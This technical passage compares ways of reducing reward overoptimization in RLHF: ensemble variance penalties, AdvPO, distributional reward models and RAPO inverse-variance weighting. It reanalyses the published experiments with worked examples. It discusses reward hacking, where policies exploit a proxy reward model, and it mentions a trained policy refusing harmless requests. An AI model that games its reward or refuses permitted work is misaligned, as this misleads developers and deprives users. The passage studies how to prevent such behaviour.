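The order changes at a $\lambda$ of about 0.15. Whether it should change depends on why the fifth model scored B so low. If B has a real flaw that the other four models missed, the penalty prevents a spurious update, but if the fifth model made a mistake, the penalty discourages a good response. None of the rules distinguishes between these cases or accounts for an error that all five models share.

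Each model's scores have an arbitrary zero point, which can distort the minimum as well as the variance. If one member scores every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the others, the minimum always comes from that member. Subtracting each member's group average from its scores fixes this too.

### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one principle. Let $p$ be the distribution of plausible rewards for a response, for example an equal chance of each ensemble member's score. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with another distribution $Q$ to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays $\beta$ for each nat of KL divergence between the two. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

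$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \Big\}$$

The adversary's best choice shifts probability towards low rewards:

$$Q^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\, e^{-r/\beta}}{C}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Its KL divergence from $p$ is $-\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[r]/\beta - \log C$. After multiplication by $\beta$, the first term cancels the expected reward, which leaves

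$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \dots$$

where $\kappa_3$ measures how lopsided the distribution is. If $p$ is normal, every term after the second is zero, and the formula is exactly the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary cannot afford to change anything and the effective reward is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, changes cost nothing and the effective reward approaches the minimum.

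| $\beta$ | Equivalent $\lambda$ | A, exact | A, Gaussian form | B, exact | B, Gaussian form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.48 | 6.47 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 3.60 | 2.75 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5.92 | 5.88 | 2.16 | −39.1 |

At $\beta = 5$ the adversary raises the probability of B's lowest score from 20% to 49%, and at $\beta = 1$ to more than 99%. The exact value can never fall below the lowest score, but the Gaussian form can. At $\beta = 0.1$ it gives B a reward of −39.1, although no reward model scored B below 2.

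In GRPO, such an extreme value also brings the advantages of the other responses in the group closer together. Suppose the other three responses have rewards of 5.5, 6.0 and 6.5. The advantages of the best and worst of these three differ by 0.59 if B's reward is 2.16, but by only 0.05 if it is −39.1.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian form as a default for small ensembles, because a few scores are not enough to estimate more than the mean and variance. With few members, the exact formula also tends to penalize too little, since a small sample often misses the rare low score. A simple compromise is to use the Gaussian form with the lowest member's score as a lower limit on the reward.

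The derivation doesn't prove that a penalty is necessary. If $p$ were exactly right, training on the plain mean would give the best expected result, because the training objective is linear in the reward. Hahami and colleagues also show that a Bayesian reading of KL-penalised training leads to $+\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which gives uncertain responses a bonus. Under that formula, B would be worth 8.6 at $\beta = 1$. Subtracting uncertainty is a precaution against $p$ being wrong, and only experiments can show whether it helps.

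### The first test with ensembles

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models. Coste and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a quarter of the labels flipped, because human raters typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time. Their main results are for proxies with 44 million parameters.

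In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt (a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats), all three rules did better than single reward models. Their final gold reward was about 30% higher than the single-model average with clean labels and about 75% higher with noisy labels. The mean led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy, but the minimum and the variance penalty (with $\lambda = 0.5$) did not with either kind of label.

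Overoptimization was harder to control with PPO. Over 3,000 steps without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering gold reward. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, and the final gold reward was much lower.

The disagreement between the five models fits this account. With noisy labels, it grew to about 2.5 times its initial level when PPO maximised their mean reward, but to only about 1.2 times with a variance penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$. The penalty apparently kept the policy away from responses that only some of the models overrated.

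Much of the benefit in best-of-$n$ sampling came from averaging alone. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the response chosen by the mean higher than one chosen by a single reward model 57.8% of the time, and the variance penalty raised this only to 58.2%. The penalty added more in PPO. With proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, the win rate against policies trained on single reward models was 56.2% for the mean and 63.1% for the variance penalty. With proxies of 7 million parameters, the figures were 50.8% and 59.0%.

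An ensemble of four reward models did noticeably better than one of three, and a fifth model added little. Picking a single model by its validation loss to save compute would not have worked, because the model with the highest loss did not lead to overoptimization in best-of-$n$ sampling, while some models with lower losses did.

These models are small by current standards. Coste and colleagues also chose $\lambda$ and the KL coefficient using the gold reward, which developers cannot observe in a real run. In several later tests, the same penalty did no better than plain training on one reward model.

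### Penalising the policy's average shift

The three ensemble rules treat each response separately. AdvPO, the training method for which Zhang and colleagues developed their last-layer uncertainty estimate, lets the adversary choose only one set of last-layer weights $\phi$ for all responses together:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\phi^\top e(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\phi^\top e(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

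The weights must stay close to the trained weights $\hat\phi$, within the region $(\phi-\hat\phi)^\top M (\phi-\hat\phi) \le b^2$, where $M$ again summarises the embeddings in the reward model's training data. The reference responses $y_{\text{ref}}$ can be any acceptable answers, such as the ones raters preferred. Write $g$ for the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of the references. Solving the inner problem replaces each reward with

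$$\hat r(x,y) - b\, \frac{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1} g}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}}$$

The penalty lowers a response's reward if its embedding points in the direction the policy has moved from the references, especially if training data are sparse in that direction. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, $b$ is 1, and $M$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so data are plentiful along the first coordinate and scarce along the second. If $g = (1, 1)$, a response with embedding $(1, 0)$ loses 0.01 and one with embedding $(0, 1)$ loses 0.995. A response with embedding $(0, -1)$ gains 0.995 because it moves the policy's average back towards the references. A penalty equal to each response's own uncertainty would instead subtract 1 from the rewards of both $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$.

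Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less pessimistic than a penalty on each response, because one set of weights usually can't be the worst case for every response at once.

They first tested AdvPO in the same gold-model setup they had used for their uncertainty estimate, with 30% of labels flipped and no KL penalty. Plain PPO overoptimized on both the dialogues and the summaries. AdvPO kept the gold reward high and the KL divergence small.

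They then trained reward models of 7 billion parameters on human preferences and compared the resulting policies directly. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, in both orders. If its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie, three people voted. The table shows how often AdvPO won, tied and lost, on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 posts to summarise.

| AdvPO compared with | Dialogues: win / tie / loss (%) | Summaries: win / tie / loss (%) |
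|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Last-layer uncertainty subtracted from each response | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| Variance penalty, three 3-billion-parameter models | 43 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

AdvPO won more often than it lost in every comparison, but the reference responses account for much of its result on summaries. Its lead over PPO there shrank from 57 points to 16 once PPO had the same references, and 16 points is only about 1.7 standard errors with 100 prompts. The choice of checkpoints also favoured AdvPO over plain PPO. Zhang and colleagues kept the PPO checkpoint with the highest proxy reward on validation prompts, which is likely to be overoptimized, but chose an AdvPO checkpoint with a high reward whose uncertainty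 had not kept rising.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retested AdvPO with newer models and Dr. GRPO as the plain baseline. They compared each policy's responses with reference responses using a separate gold model, or GPT-4.1 Nano for the two larger policies.

| Task and policy | Starting policy (%) | Dr. GRPO (%) | AdvPO (%) |
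|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 58.1 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 36.0 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 |

AdvPO helped most where plain training went badly. On general instructions, Dr. GRPO left both policies worse than they had started, while with AdvPO they ended at about their starting level. On summaries with the Qwen models, where plain training worked well, AdvPO did worse than plain training in one case and matched it in the other. The AdvPO results for the two larger policies on summaries each come from a single run.

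In the tests by Ono and colleagues, each training step also took 45% to 53% longer with AdvPO than with Dr. GRPO. Computing $M$ requires the reward model's training data, which developers who download a reward model may not have. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a related penalty that replaces $M$ with the covariance of embeddings under the supervised fine-tuned model, from which the policy starts.

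### Penalties from distributional reward models

A reward model that outputs a distribution can supply the penalty without an ensemble. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model called PURM to output a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response. For the penalty, they measured how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with that of another response:

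$$\mathrm{BC} = \frac{\sqrt{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}}{s}\; e^{-\Delta^2/(4s^2)}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the two means, and $s^2$ is the sum of the two variances. BC, the Bhattacharyya coefficient, is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions that barely overlap. The uncertainty $u$ is the average BC over the responses sampled so far in the run, limited to the latest million. The reward becomes $\mu - \lambda u$, with $\lambda = 10$.

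Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO on prompts from a public dialogue dataset. GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's responses with GPT-4o's. With an ordinary reward model, the win rate peaked at 49.1% after 640 steps. With PURM, it peaked at 54.7% after 960 steps. Training on the minimum score from five reward models reached 50.3%, and training with the variance penalty reached 47.8%, both after 896 steps. At its best checkpoint, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model refused some harmless requests that the PURM-trained policy answered.

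Subtracting $\sigma$ gave worse results than subtracting the overlap. But the overlap also shrinks as a score moves away from the typical score, whether or not the score is right. Suppose all standard deviations are 1 and the other responses have a mean reward of 0. A response with a mean of 0 then has an overlap of 1 and loses 10 points, while a response with a mean of 4 has an overlap of 0.14 and loses only 1.4. The penalty therefore widens a 4-point lead to 12.6 points. If the high-scoring response had a standard deviation of 4, it would lose 5.4 points, so the method penalises uncertain high scores more than confident ones. However, it also widens the lead of a response whose high score is confident but wrong, and the experiment doesn't show how often that happens.

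*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on a reward that gave extra weight to bad outcomes. Compared with training on the expected reward, this raised the 5% to 25% quantiles of the predicted reward and left its mean about the same. The same reward model produced both the training signal and these measurements, so the result shows that the penalty affected the policy, but not that the policy's responses were better.

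### Choosing the size of the penalty

A value of $\lambda$ from one project rarely transfers directly to another, because its correct size depends on the scale of the rewards and on how the variance is defined. Doubling every score quadruples the variance, so $\lambda$ has to halve to keep the same balance. Coste and colleagues divide the sum of squares by $K$, whereas the formula in the previous section divides by $K-1$. With five members, their $\lambda$ of 0.5 corresponds to 0.4 under the second definition.

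The derivation by Hahami and colleagues suggests $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$ if the adversary's $\beta$ equals the coefficient of the KL penalty. They assume this for simplicity and note that the two can differ. In practice, the two probably should differ. With the KL coefficient of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, the formula gives $\lambda = 50$, a hundred times the 0.5 that worked in their experiments. If a developer turns off the KL penalty, the formula gives no finite value. Hahami and colleagues suggest that choosing $\lambda$ freely may compensate for variances that are too large or too small.

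Another approach sets the penalty from an acceptable error rate. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies this to best-of-$n$ sampling by selecting the response with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward. For a normally distributed estimate, a one-sided 5% level means subtracting 1.645 standard deviations. In the example with five reward models, A would score 5.74 and B 2.38. Because the penalty uses the standard deviation, its multiplier does not depend on the scale of the rewards, but the standard deviations must be roughly accurate.

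Most developers will try several values of $\lambda$. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values worked well. Sun and colleagues found a narrower range for their penalty. Setting $\lambda = 0$ behaved much like an ordinary reward model, $\lambda = 10$ worked best, and at $\lambda = 50$ the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. Comparing values with one run each can mislead. *RVPO* (2026), which penalises variance across several training objectives instead of across several reward models, ran each penalty size once on medical questions, and performance rose and fell irregularly as the penalty grew.

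The training curves can narrow the search.

| Quantity | $\lambda$ too small | $\lambda$ too large |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement on current responses | Keeps rising | Falls below its initial level |
| Mean score before the penalty | Keeps rising | Hardly rises, or falls |
| Held-out score | Rises, then falls | Hardly improves, or is unstable |
| KL divergence | Keeps growing with no held-out gain | Often stays small |

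If $\lambda$ is too small, the run looks like ordinary overoptimization. If it is too large, the policy can raise its reward more easily by writing text on which the reward models agree than by writing better text. The penalized reward may rise in either case, so a developer should log the mean score and the penalty separately.

Zhang and colleagues used two of these signs to set the size of AdvPO's confidence region. They tried $b^2$ values of 1, 5, 10 and 15. Among the values that stopped the average uncertainty from rising late in the run, they chose the one with the highest reward on validation prompts. That reward came from the reward model they were training against, so an independent held-out score would be a safer criterion.

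A developer can also rule out bad values of $\lambda$ before starting a run. For two responses to the same prompt, the penalty matters only if it reverses their order, as it does for A and B once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.15. The developer can take responses from an earlier run that overoptimized, list the pairs that each candidate $\lambda$ would reverse, and have raters judge a few hundred of them. If raters prefer the response that the penalty favours in clearly more than half of these pairs, the penalty corrects more errors than it introduces. If they are split evenly, it only adds noise to the ranking.

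## Scaling down updates by reward variance

Weighting treats an uncertain score as weak evidence that should move the policy only a little in either direction, whereas a penalty counts the uncertainty against the response. A developer can divide each response's advantage by the variance of its score, multiply the advantage by a factor between 0 and 1 that falls as uncertainty rises, or set the advantage to zero when the uncertainty is too high.

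### Dividing instead of subtracting

Suppose a group like the one with the padded response has scores of 8, 5, 3 and 20, with noise variances of 1, 1, 1 and 100. The response scoring 8 is good, and the one scoring 20 is an outlier whose score means little. Plain GRPO gives the good response an advantage of −0.15 and the outlier +1.67.

A variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ lowers the outlier's reward to 10, which is still the highest in the group. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the reward falls to −30 and the advantage to −1.72. The other three responses then have positive advantages, from +0.75 for the good one down to +0.42 for the worst. The policy mostly learns to avoid the outlier, even though the outlier may not be bad.

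Dividing by the variance removes nearly all of the outlier's influence. Its score is about 15 points above a sensible baseline, and dividing by the variance of 100 reduces that to about 0.15. If the same response had scored −10, about 15 points below the baseline, a penalty would have lowered its score further, while division would have left about −0.15.

The choice between a penalty and weighting depends on which errors a developer expects. If uncertain scores are mostly too high, as they tend to be among the top-scoring responses, a penalty corrects them on average. If they are as likely to be too low as too high, a penalty discourages unfamiliar responses for no good reason. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, a talk on this approach, Gopalan says the aim of weighting is to keep the language model from moving far in directions where the reward model's scores are uncertain.

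### Deriving the weights

Banerjee and colleagues derive a weighting rule by limiting how much noise an update may pick up. Consider one prompt with a fixed set of possible responses. Response $i$ has proxy reward $R_i$ with error variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the update changes its probability by $d_i$. These changes add up to zero. The average reward appears to rise by $\sum_i R_i d_i$. If the errors are independent, this apparent gain differs from the true gain by a random amount with variance $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 d_i^2$. The best update for a given amount of noise solves

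$$\max_d \; \sum_i R_i d_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 d_i^2 \le \varepsilon, \qquad \sum_i d_i = 0$$

With a multiplier $\beta$ for the noise limit and $c$ for the zero-sum condition, setting the derivative to zero gives $R_i - c = \beta \sigma_i^2 d_i$. The update is therefore proportional to

$$S_i = \frac{R_i - c}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad c = \frac{\sum_j R_j/\sigma_j^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}$$

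This is inverse-variance weighting. The variance affects both the size of each response's score and the baseline $c$, which is a weighted mean of the group. In the four-response example, $c$ is 5.38, close to the 5.33 it would be without the outlier. The plain mean, outlier included, is 9. Banerjee and colleagues train on $S$ and call the method Risk-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO).

The theorem behind RAPO compares update rules by their risk, the probability that an update leaves the average true reward no higher than it was under the starting policy. This probability is taken over possible reward models, each with its own random errors. Each rule maximises the noisy reward within a trust region, a limit on how far the policy may move, and measures that distance with a quadratic formula. Of all such rules, the one whose formula uses the covariance of the reward errors has the lowest risk.

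The proof reduces each rule to a single normal variable, a fixed weighted sum of the noisy rewards that has the same sign as the true gain when the update is small enough. If this sum has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the risk is $\Phi(-m/s)$, and the covariance formula maximizes $m/s$. Suppose the four true rewards are 8, 5, 3 and 4, so the outlier's true reward is mediocre. The plain update has $m = 14$ and $s = 10.6$, which gives a risk of 9.4%. The weighted update has $m = 12.7$ and $s = 3.56$, which gives a risk of 0.02%.

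The theorem assumes that the reward errors are normally distributed with mean zero and that their covariance is known exactly. It also assumes that true quality differs between responses to at least one prompt, and that the update is small enough that no response's probability can reach zero. The theorem doesn't cover an error that every reward model makes, because such an error has a non-zero mean.

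Risk also doesn't depend on the size of the gain. Shrinking an update to a tenth of its size leaves the sign of its gain, and therefore its risk, unchanged. The theorem is about how to avoid making the policy worse, and it doesn't imply that a weighted update improves the policy more on average.

### Shrinking or dropping uncertain responses

UARM, the quantile method of Pan and colleagues, includes a formula for the advantage as well as an uncertainty estimate. It converts the width of each prediction interval into a noise variance $v_i$ and subtracts the average noise variance $\bar v$ from the variance $\sigma^2$ of the group's scores. The remainder, $\tau^2$, estimates how much true quality varies within the group:

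$$\tau^2 = \max(0,\; \sigma^2 - \bar v) + \zeta, \qquad w_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v_i}, \qquad A_i = w_i\,\frac{r_i - \mu}{\tau}$$

Here $\mu$ is the ordinary mean of the group and $\zeta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The reliability weight $w_i$ has the same form as the factor that converts a noisy score into an expected true reward, and it levels off at 1 for reliable scores. RAPO's weight, $1/\sigma^2$, has no upper limit, so a response whose variance estimate happens to be near zero can dominate the update.

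In the example, subtracting the average noise variance of 25.75 from the group variance of 43.5 leaves a signal variance of 17.75. The reliable responses get a weight of 0.95, and the outlier gets 0.15.

If the average noise variance exceeds the group variance, the estimated signal drops to $\zeta$ and all the advantages are close to zero. One very uncertain response can cause this by itself, as happens in the example once the outlier's noise variance passes 171. The published conversion makes this more likely because it divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645. For normally distributed errors, the half-width is 1.645 standard deviations, so the formula overstates the noise variance by a factor of four. In the example, it would give variances of 4, 4, 4 and 400, and the policy would learn almost nothing from the group. Dividing the half-width by 1.645 instead corrects the error.

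Pan and colleagues report no training runs with this formula and leave online training to future work. They claim in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking and improves alignment compared with GRPO, but their experiments test only the reward model's predictions on fixed datasets.

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule. Two language models rate each response from 1 to 5 against a list of criteria. If their ratings differ by more than a threshold, the rule replaces the response's reward with the average reward of the responses in the group on which the judges roughly agreed, which makes its advantage exactly zero. The threshold is a fraction of the scale's four-point range, so 0.30 means a gap of 1.2 points.

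### The four responses under each rule

| Response | Score | Noise variance | GRPO | UARM | RAPO score | Outlier dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 8 | 1 | −0.15 | −0.22 | +2.62 | +1.50 |
| Second | 5 | 1 | −0.61 | −0.90 | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| Third | 3 | 1 | −0.91 | −1.35 | −2.38 | −1.31 |
| Outlier | 20 | 100 | +1.67 | +0.39 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 0 | −2.08 | 0 | 0 |

UARM cuts the outlier's advantage by three quarters but still discourages the good response, slightly more than GRPO does. This happens because the outlier raises the unweighted mean $\mu$ to 9, and UARM applies the reliability weight only after subtracting that mean. UARM's advantages also no longer add up to zero, so this update lowers the probability of the sampled responses overall. Replacing $\mu$ with RAPO's weighted baseline would give the good response an advantage of about +0.59 and the outlier +0.52.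 This would correct the sign for the good response, but the update would encourage the outlier almost as much.

RAPO and dropping both rank the good response first and rank the rest almost the same way. Doubling every reward halves RAPO's scores, so they are in different units from advantages and a developer has to rescale them before training. The last column assumes that the advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues describe this division in their method but list reward scaling as off in their settings. Without the division, the last column would be +2.67, −0.33, −2.33 and 0.

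Neither method can detect that the outlier is mediocre. If its true reward were 20, both would discard the best response in the group. With fresh noise in every batch, plain training would eventually learn such a response, while the weighted update would learn it slowly or not at all.

Weighting therefore changes what the policy optimises. *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (2026) acknowledges this for a related method, GCPO, which weights whole prompts instead of single responses. GCPO gives less weight to prompts whose sampled responses are inconsistent in meaning and more to those whose rewards are informative. This makes the gradient less noisy, but it is no longer an unbiased estimate of the original gradient, and nobody has analysed whether such training converges.

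### Simulations with known variances

Banerjee and colleagues first illustrate the effect with three options. The worst option has the highest and least certain estimated reward, and the starting policy picks each option equally often. Over 1,000 simulated sets of rewards, an update made without the variances had a 39% chance of doing worse than the starting policy. Using the variances reduced this to 0.15%. These conditions favour weighting because the variances are exact and the least reliable estimate is the misleading one.

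Results were more moderate in larger simulations with 50 to 1,000 options, where the largest error variance could be up to 50 times the smallest. The weighted update did worse than the starting policy in 5% to 7% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% for the plain update. A variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ did about as well as the plain update, while one with $\lambda = 1$ did worse than the starting policy in 20% to 33% of cases.

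These simulations understate how well an uncertainty penalty would work in real training. The simulated errors have mean zero whatever their variance, so an uncertain option is as likely to be overrated as underrated, and the penalty subtracts an amount unrelated to the option's quality. In real training, however, the policy increasingly produces responses that the reward model overrates.

The advantage of weighting depends on how much the variances differ. In another set of simulations, the plain and weighted updates had the same risk when all the variances were equal. When the variances covered a tenfold range, the risk was 0.4% for the plain update and 0.1% for the weighted update. For a 200-fold range, the risks were 10.5% and 2.4%.

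The policy's flexibility affects the risk more than the weights do. A language model can't adjust the probability of each response separately, because changing a parameter affects many responses at once. In a test with eight options, the weighted update had a risk of 0.8% when the policy could move in all seven directions. When it could move in only two, the risk was 15.0% with weights and 17.7% without them.

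Banerjee and colleagues also tested updates too large for the theorem to cover. With a trust region 200 times the largest permitted size, the risk was 9.9% for the plain update and 2.8% for the weighted one, each about three times what the formula predicted. The weighted update was safer on average but clearly riskier in one of the 20 simulated problems, a result the theorem rules out for small updates.

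### From the theorem to a usable algorithm

For a language model, no usable update is small enough to satisfy the theorem. The theorem's limit on update size depends on the probability of the least likely response, and a response of a few hundred tokens can have a probability of $e^{-300}$ or less. Computers can't represent a trust region that small in ordinary precision.

PPO also uses a KL penalty instead of a noise limit. For small changes, the KL divergence is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i d_i^2/\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is the starting probability of response $i$. Maximising a score under a KL limit produces changes proportional to $\pi_i$ times the centred score, so the probabilities of likely responses change more. Cancelling the factor $\pi_i$ requires training on $S_i/\pi_i$. Banerjee and colleagues found that the starting probabilities of 16 responses to the same prompt typically spanned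 56 nats, a factor of about $10^{24}$, so the rarest response would determine the whole update. RAPO therefore trains on $S$ itself and loses the guarantee.

They measured how much this compromise worsened the results on 512 prompts with 16 candidate responses each, where they could solve every version exactly. They set the ratio between the highest and lowest candidate probabilities.

| Ratio of largest to smallest starting probability | Plain reward, KL limit (%) | RAPO (%) | Optimal weighting (%) |
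|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| 5 | 30.2 | 24.9 | 23.6 |
| 20 | 31.8 | 27.3 | 23.4 |

At a ratio of 20, RAPO keeps about half of the possible improvement, but that ratio is only 3 nats, far below the 56 nats of real responses. In a simulation with 100 options and a range of about 9 nats, a closely related method had a 37.4% risk of ending below the starting policy. That risk was only slightly lower than with an unweighted update under the KL limit (41.4%), and higher than with a plain update without that limit (19.4%).

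RAPO also approximates the weights by using the variance of each response's raw score and ignoring correlations between responses. It therefore counts each reward model's arbitrary offset as noise, which the theorem's exact formula does not. If two responses have error variances of 1 and 100, their weights should differ by a factor of 100. An offset with variance 20 raises the variances to 21 and 120, and the factor falls to 5.7. Subtracting each reward model's group mean first, as with the variance penalty, removes the offset.

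That fix needs several responses per prompt, and the PPO experiments used only one. With a single response, the weighted baseline equals that response's own score, so $S$ is always zero. Banerjee and colleagues therefore used one baseline for the whole batch, which compares raw scores across prompts. GRPO would suit RAPO better because it already samples several responses per prompt, but they did not test this combination.

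### PPO on two language models

The PPO experiments used 20 reward heads on a shared 1-billion-parameter backbone, trained on about 9,700 human comparisons. Each run used one head as its reward and estimated the variance from the other 19. A separate reward model provided the gold reward on 128 held-out prompts. For each KL limit, Banerjee and colleagues took the last checkpoint within that limit and recorded whether its gold reward was no higher than the starting policy's.

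| Policy and method | KL limit 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, plain PPO | 15.5 | 16.2 | 20.2 | 26.7 | 37.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B, variance penalty | 15.7 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 26.3 | 37.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B, RAPO | 14.8 | 16.3 | 18.7 | 21.5 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain PPO | 27.7 | 36.3 | 47.2 | 55.3 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, variance penalty | 26.7 | 33.8 | 46.2 | 53.5 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RAPO | 7.0 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 4.7 |

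The entries are percentages of runs. RAPO made little difference to Pythia at tight limits and helped more at loose ones. On Qwen, it made a large difference at every limit. It still did clearly better on Qwen with smaller ensembles, although its risk rose to between 14% and 22% with five heads.

The reward heads ranked only 58.6% of held-out comparisons correctly on average, so plain training relied on a very weak signal. Weighting may help less with a better reward model. The comparison with the variance penalty is weak evidence against penalties. Banerjee and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$ because it had worked best for Coste and colleagues, but the right value depends on the scale of the rewards. The penalty's results are so close to those of plain PPO that it probably changed very little.

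Some of the numbers are hard to reconcile. The text gives 20 samples for Qwen, but the table of sample counts lists 60 to 69. Plain PPO's risk at the tightest limit rises from 27.7% with 20 heads to 48.2% with five, although plain PPO doesn't use the variance estimate; different runs may have been averaged. For Pythia, 76 samples can yield a risk of 15.8% or 17.1%, but not the reported 16.2%, so the calculation must include a step missing from the description. The Qwen result is too large for rounding to explain, but it needs replication.

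### Smaller steps or better ones?

A method can have a low risk and still improve the gold reward only slightly. Suppose one method improves the gold reward by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs, and another improves it by 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first has a risk of 5% and the second 16%, but most developers would prefer the second. Banerjee and colleagues don't report the average gold reward of their policies, so we can't tell from their results which kind of method RAPO is.

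The paper also doesn't report how far the policies moved from the starting policy. Each column of the table includes any checkpoint within that column's KL limit, so a policy that stops at 0.4 nats appears in all five. RAPO's risk on Qwen hardly changes between limits of 0.5 and 8, while plain PPO's more than doubles. This could mean that the weighted updates point in better directions, or that the RAPO policies stayed close to the starting policy.

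Two details suggest that smaller steps are not the whole explanation. First, RAPO rescales its scores to match the overall size of the unweighted ones. In the four-response example, this would multiply the weighted scores by 3.7, giving the good response +9.7 and the outlier +0.5. The total signal is as strong as before, but it comes from different responses. Second, a policy that had not moved at all should score below the starting policy about half the time, because both measurements are noisy, so a 5% risk of doing so suggests a real improvement.

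One weakness of the second argument is that the starting policy's gold reward comes from a single set of responses. If that set scored one standard error below the policy's true average, an unchanged policy would score below it only 16% of the time. Sampling several sets of responses from the starting policy would settle this and take little compute. A developer testing RAPO should also plot average gold reward against the KL divergence that each run actually reached, and compare the methods at equal divergence.

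### Eighty policies with and without weights

An earlier study by the same researchers does report averages. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiplied the KL charge for each response by its reward variance:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[R(x,y) - \beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Moving towards an uncertain response costs more, so the policy does it less. The paper gives the solution as $\pi_0 \exp(R/\beta\sigma^2)$, rescaled to add up to 1, but this depends on the arbitrary zero point of the rewards. In the example $R/\sigma^2$ is 8 for the good response and 0.2 for the outlier. Subtracting 10 from every reward turns these into −2 and +0.1, and the outlier comes out ahead. Solving the problem with the condition that probabilities add up to 1 gives

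$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda_x}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)} - 1\Big)$$

where the constant $\lambda_x$ acts as a baseline for the prompt, much like $c$ in RAPO.

This objective also favours responses with more certain rewards, even when the rewards are equal. Suppose two responses start at 50% each and have the same reward, with variances of 1 and 4. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy produces the lower-variance response 74% of the time, because lowering the probability of a high-variance response greatly increases the objective. RAPO would leave both at 50%. The earlier method therefore combines weighting with something like a penalty on variance.

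For each of seven combinations of policy and reward source, the researchers trained 80 policies with plain PPO and 80 with the weighted version.

| Policy and reward source | Spread of outcomes, plain ÷ weighted | Mean, plain | Mean, weighted | Risk, plain (%) | Risk, weighted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ten reward heads | 6.3 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 29 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3.3 | 29.21 | 29.25 | 48 | 41 |
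| Mistral-7B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.0 | 33.09 | 33.06 | 36 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-V3 | 3.0 | 45.97 | 45.98 | 18 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.5 | 28.37 | 28.36 | 29 | 24 |
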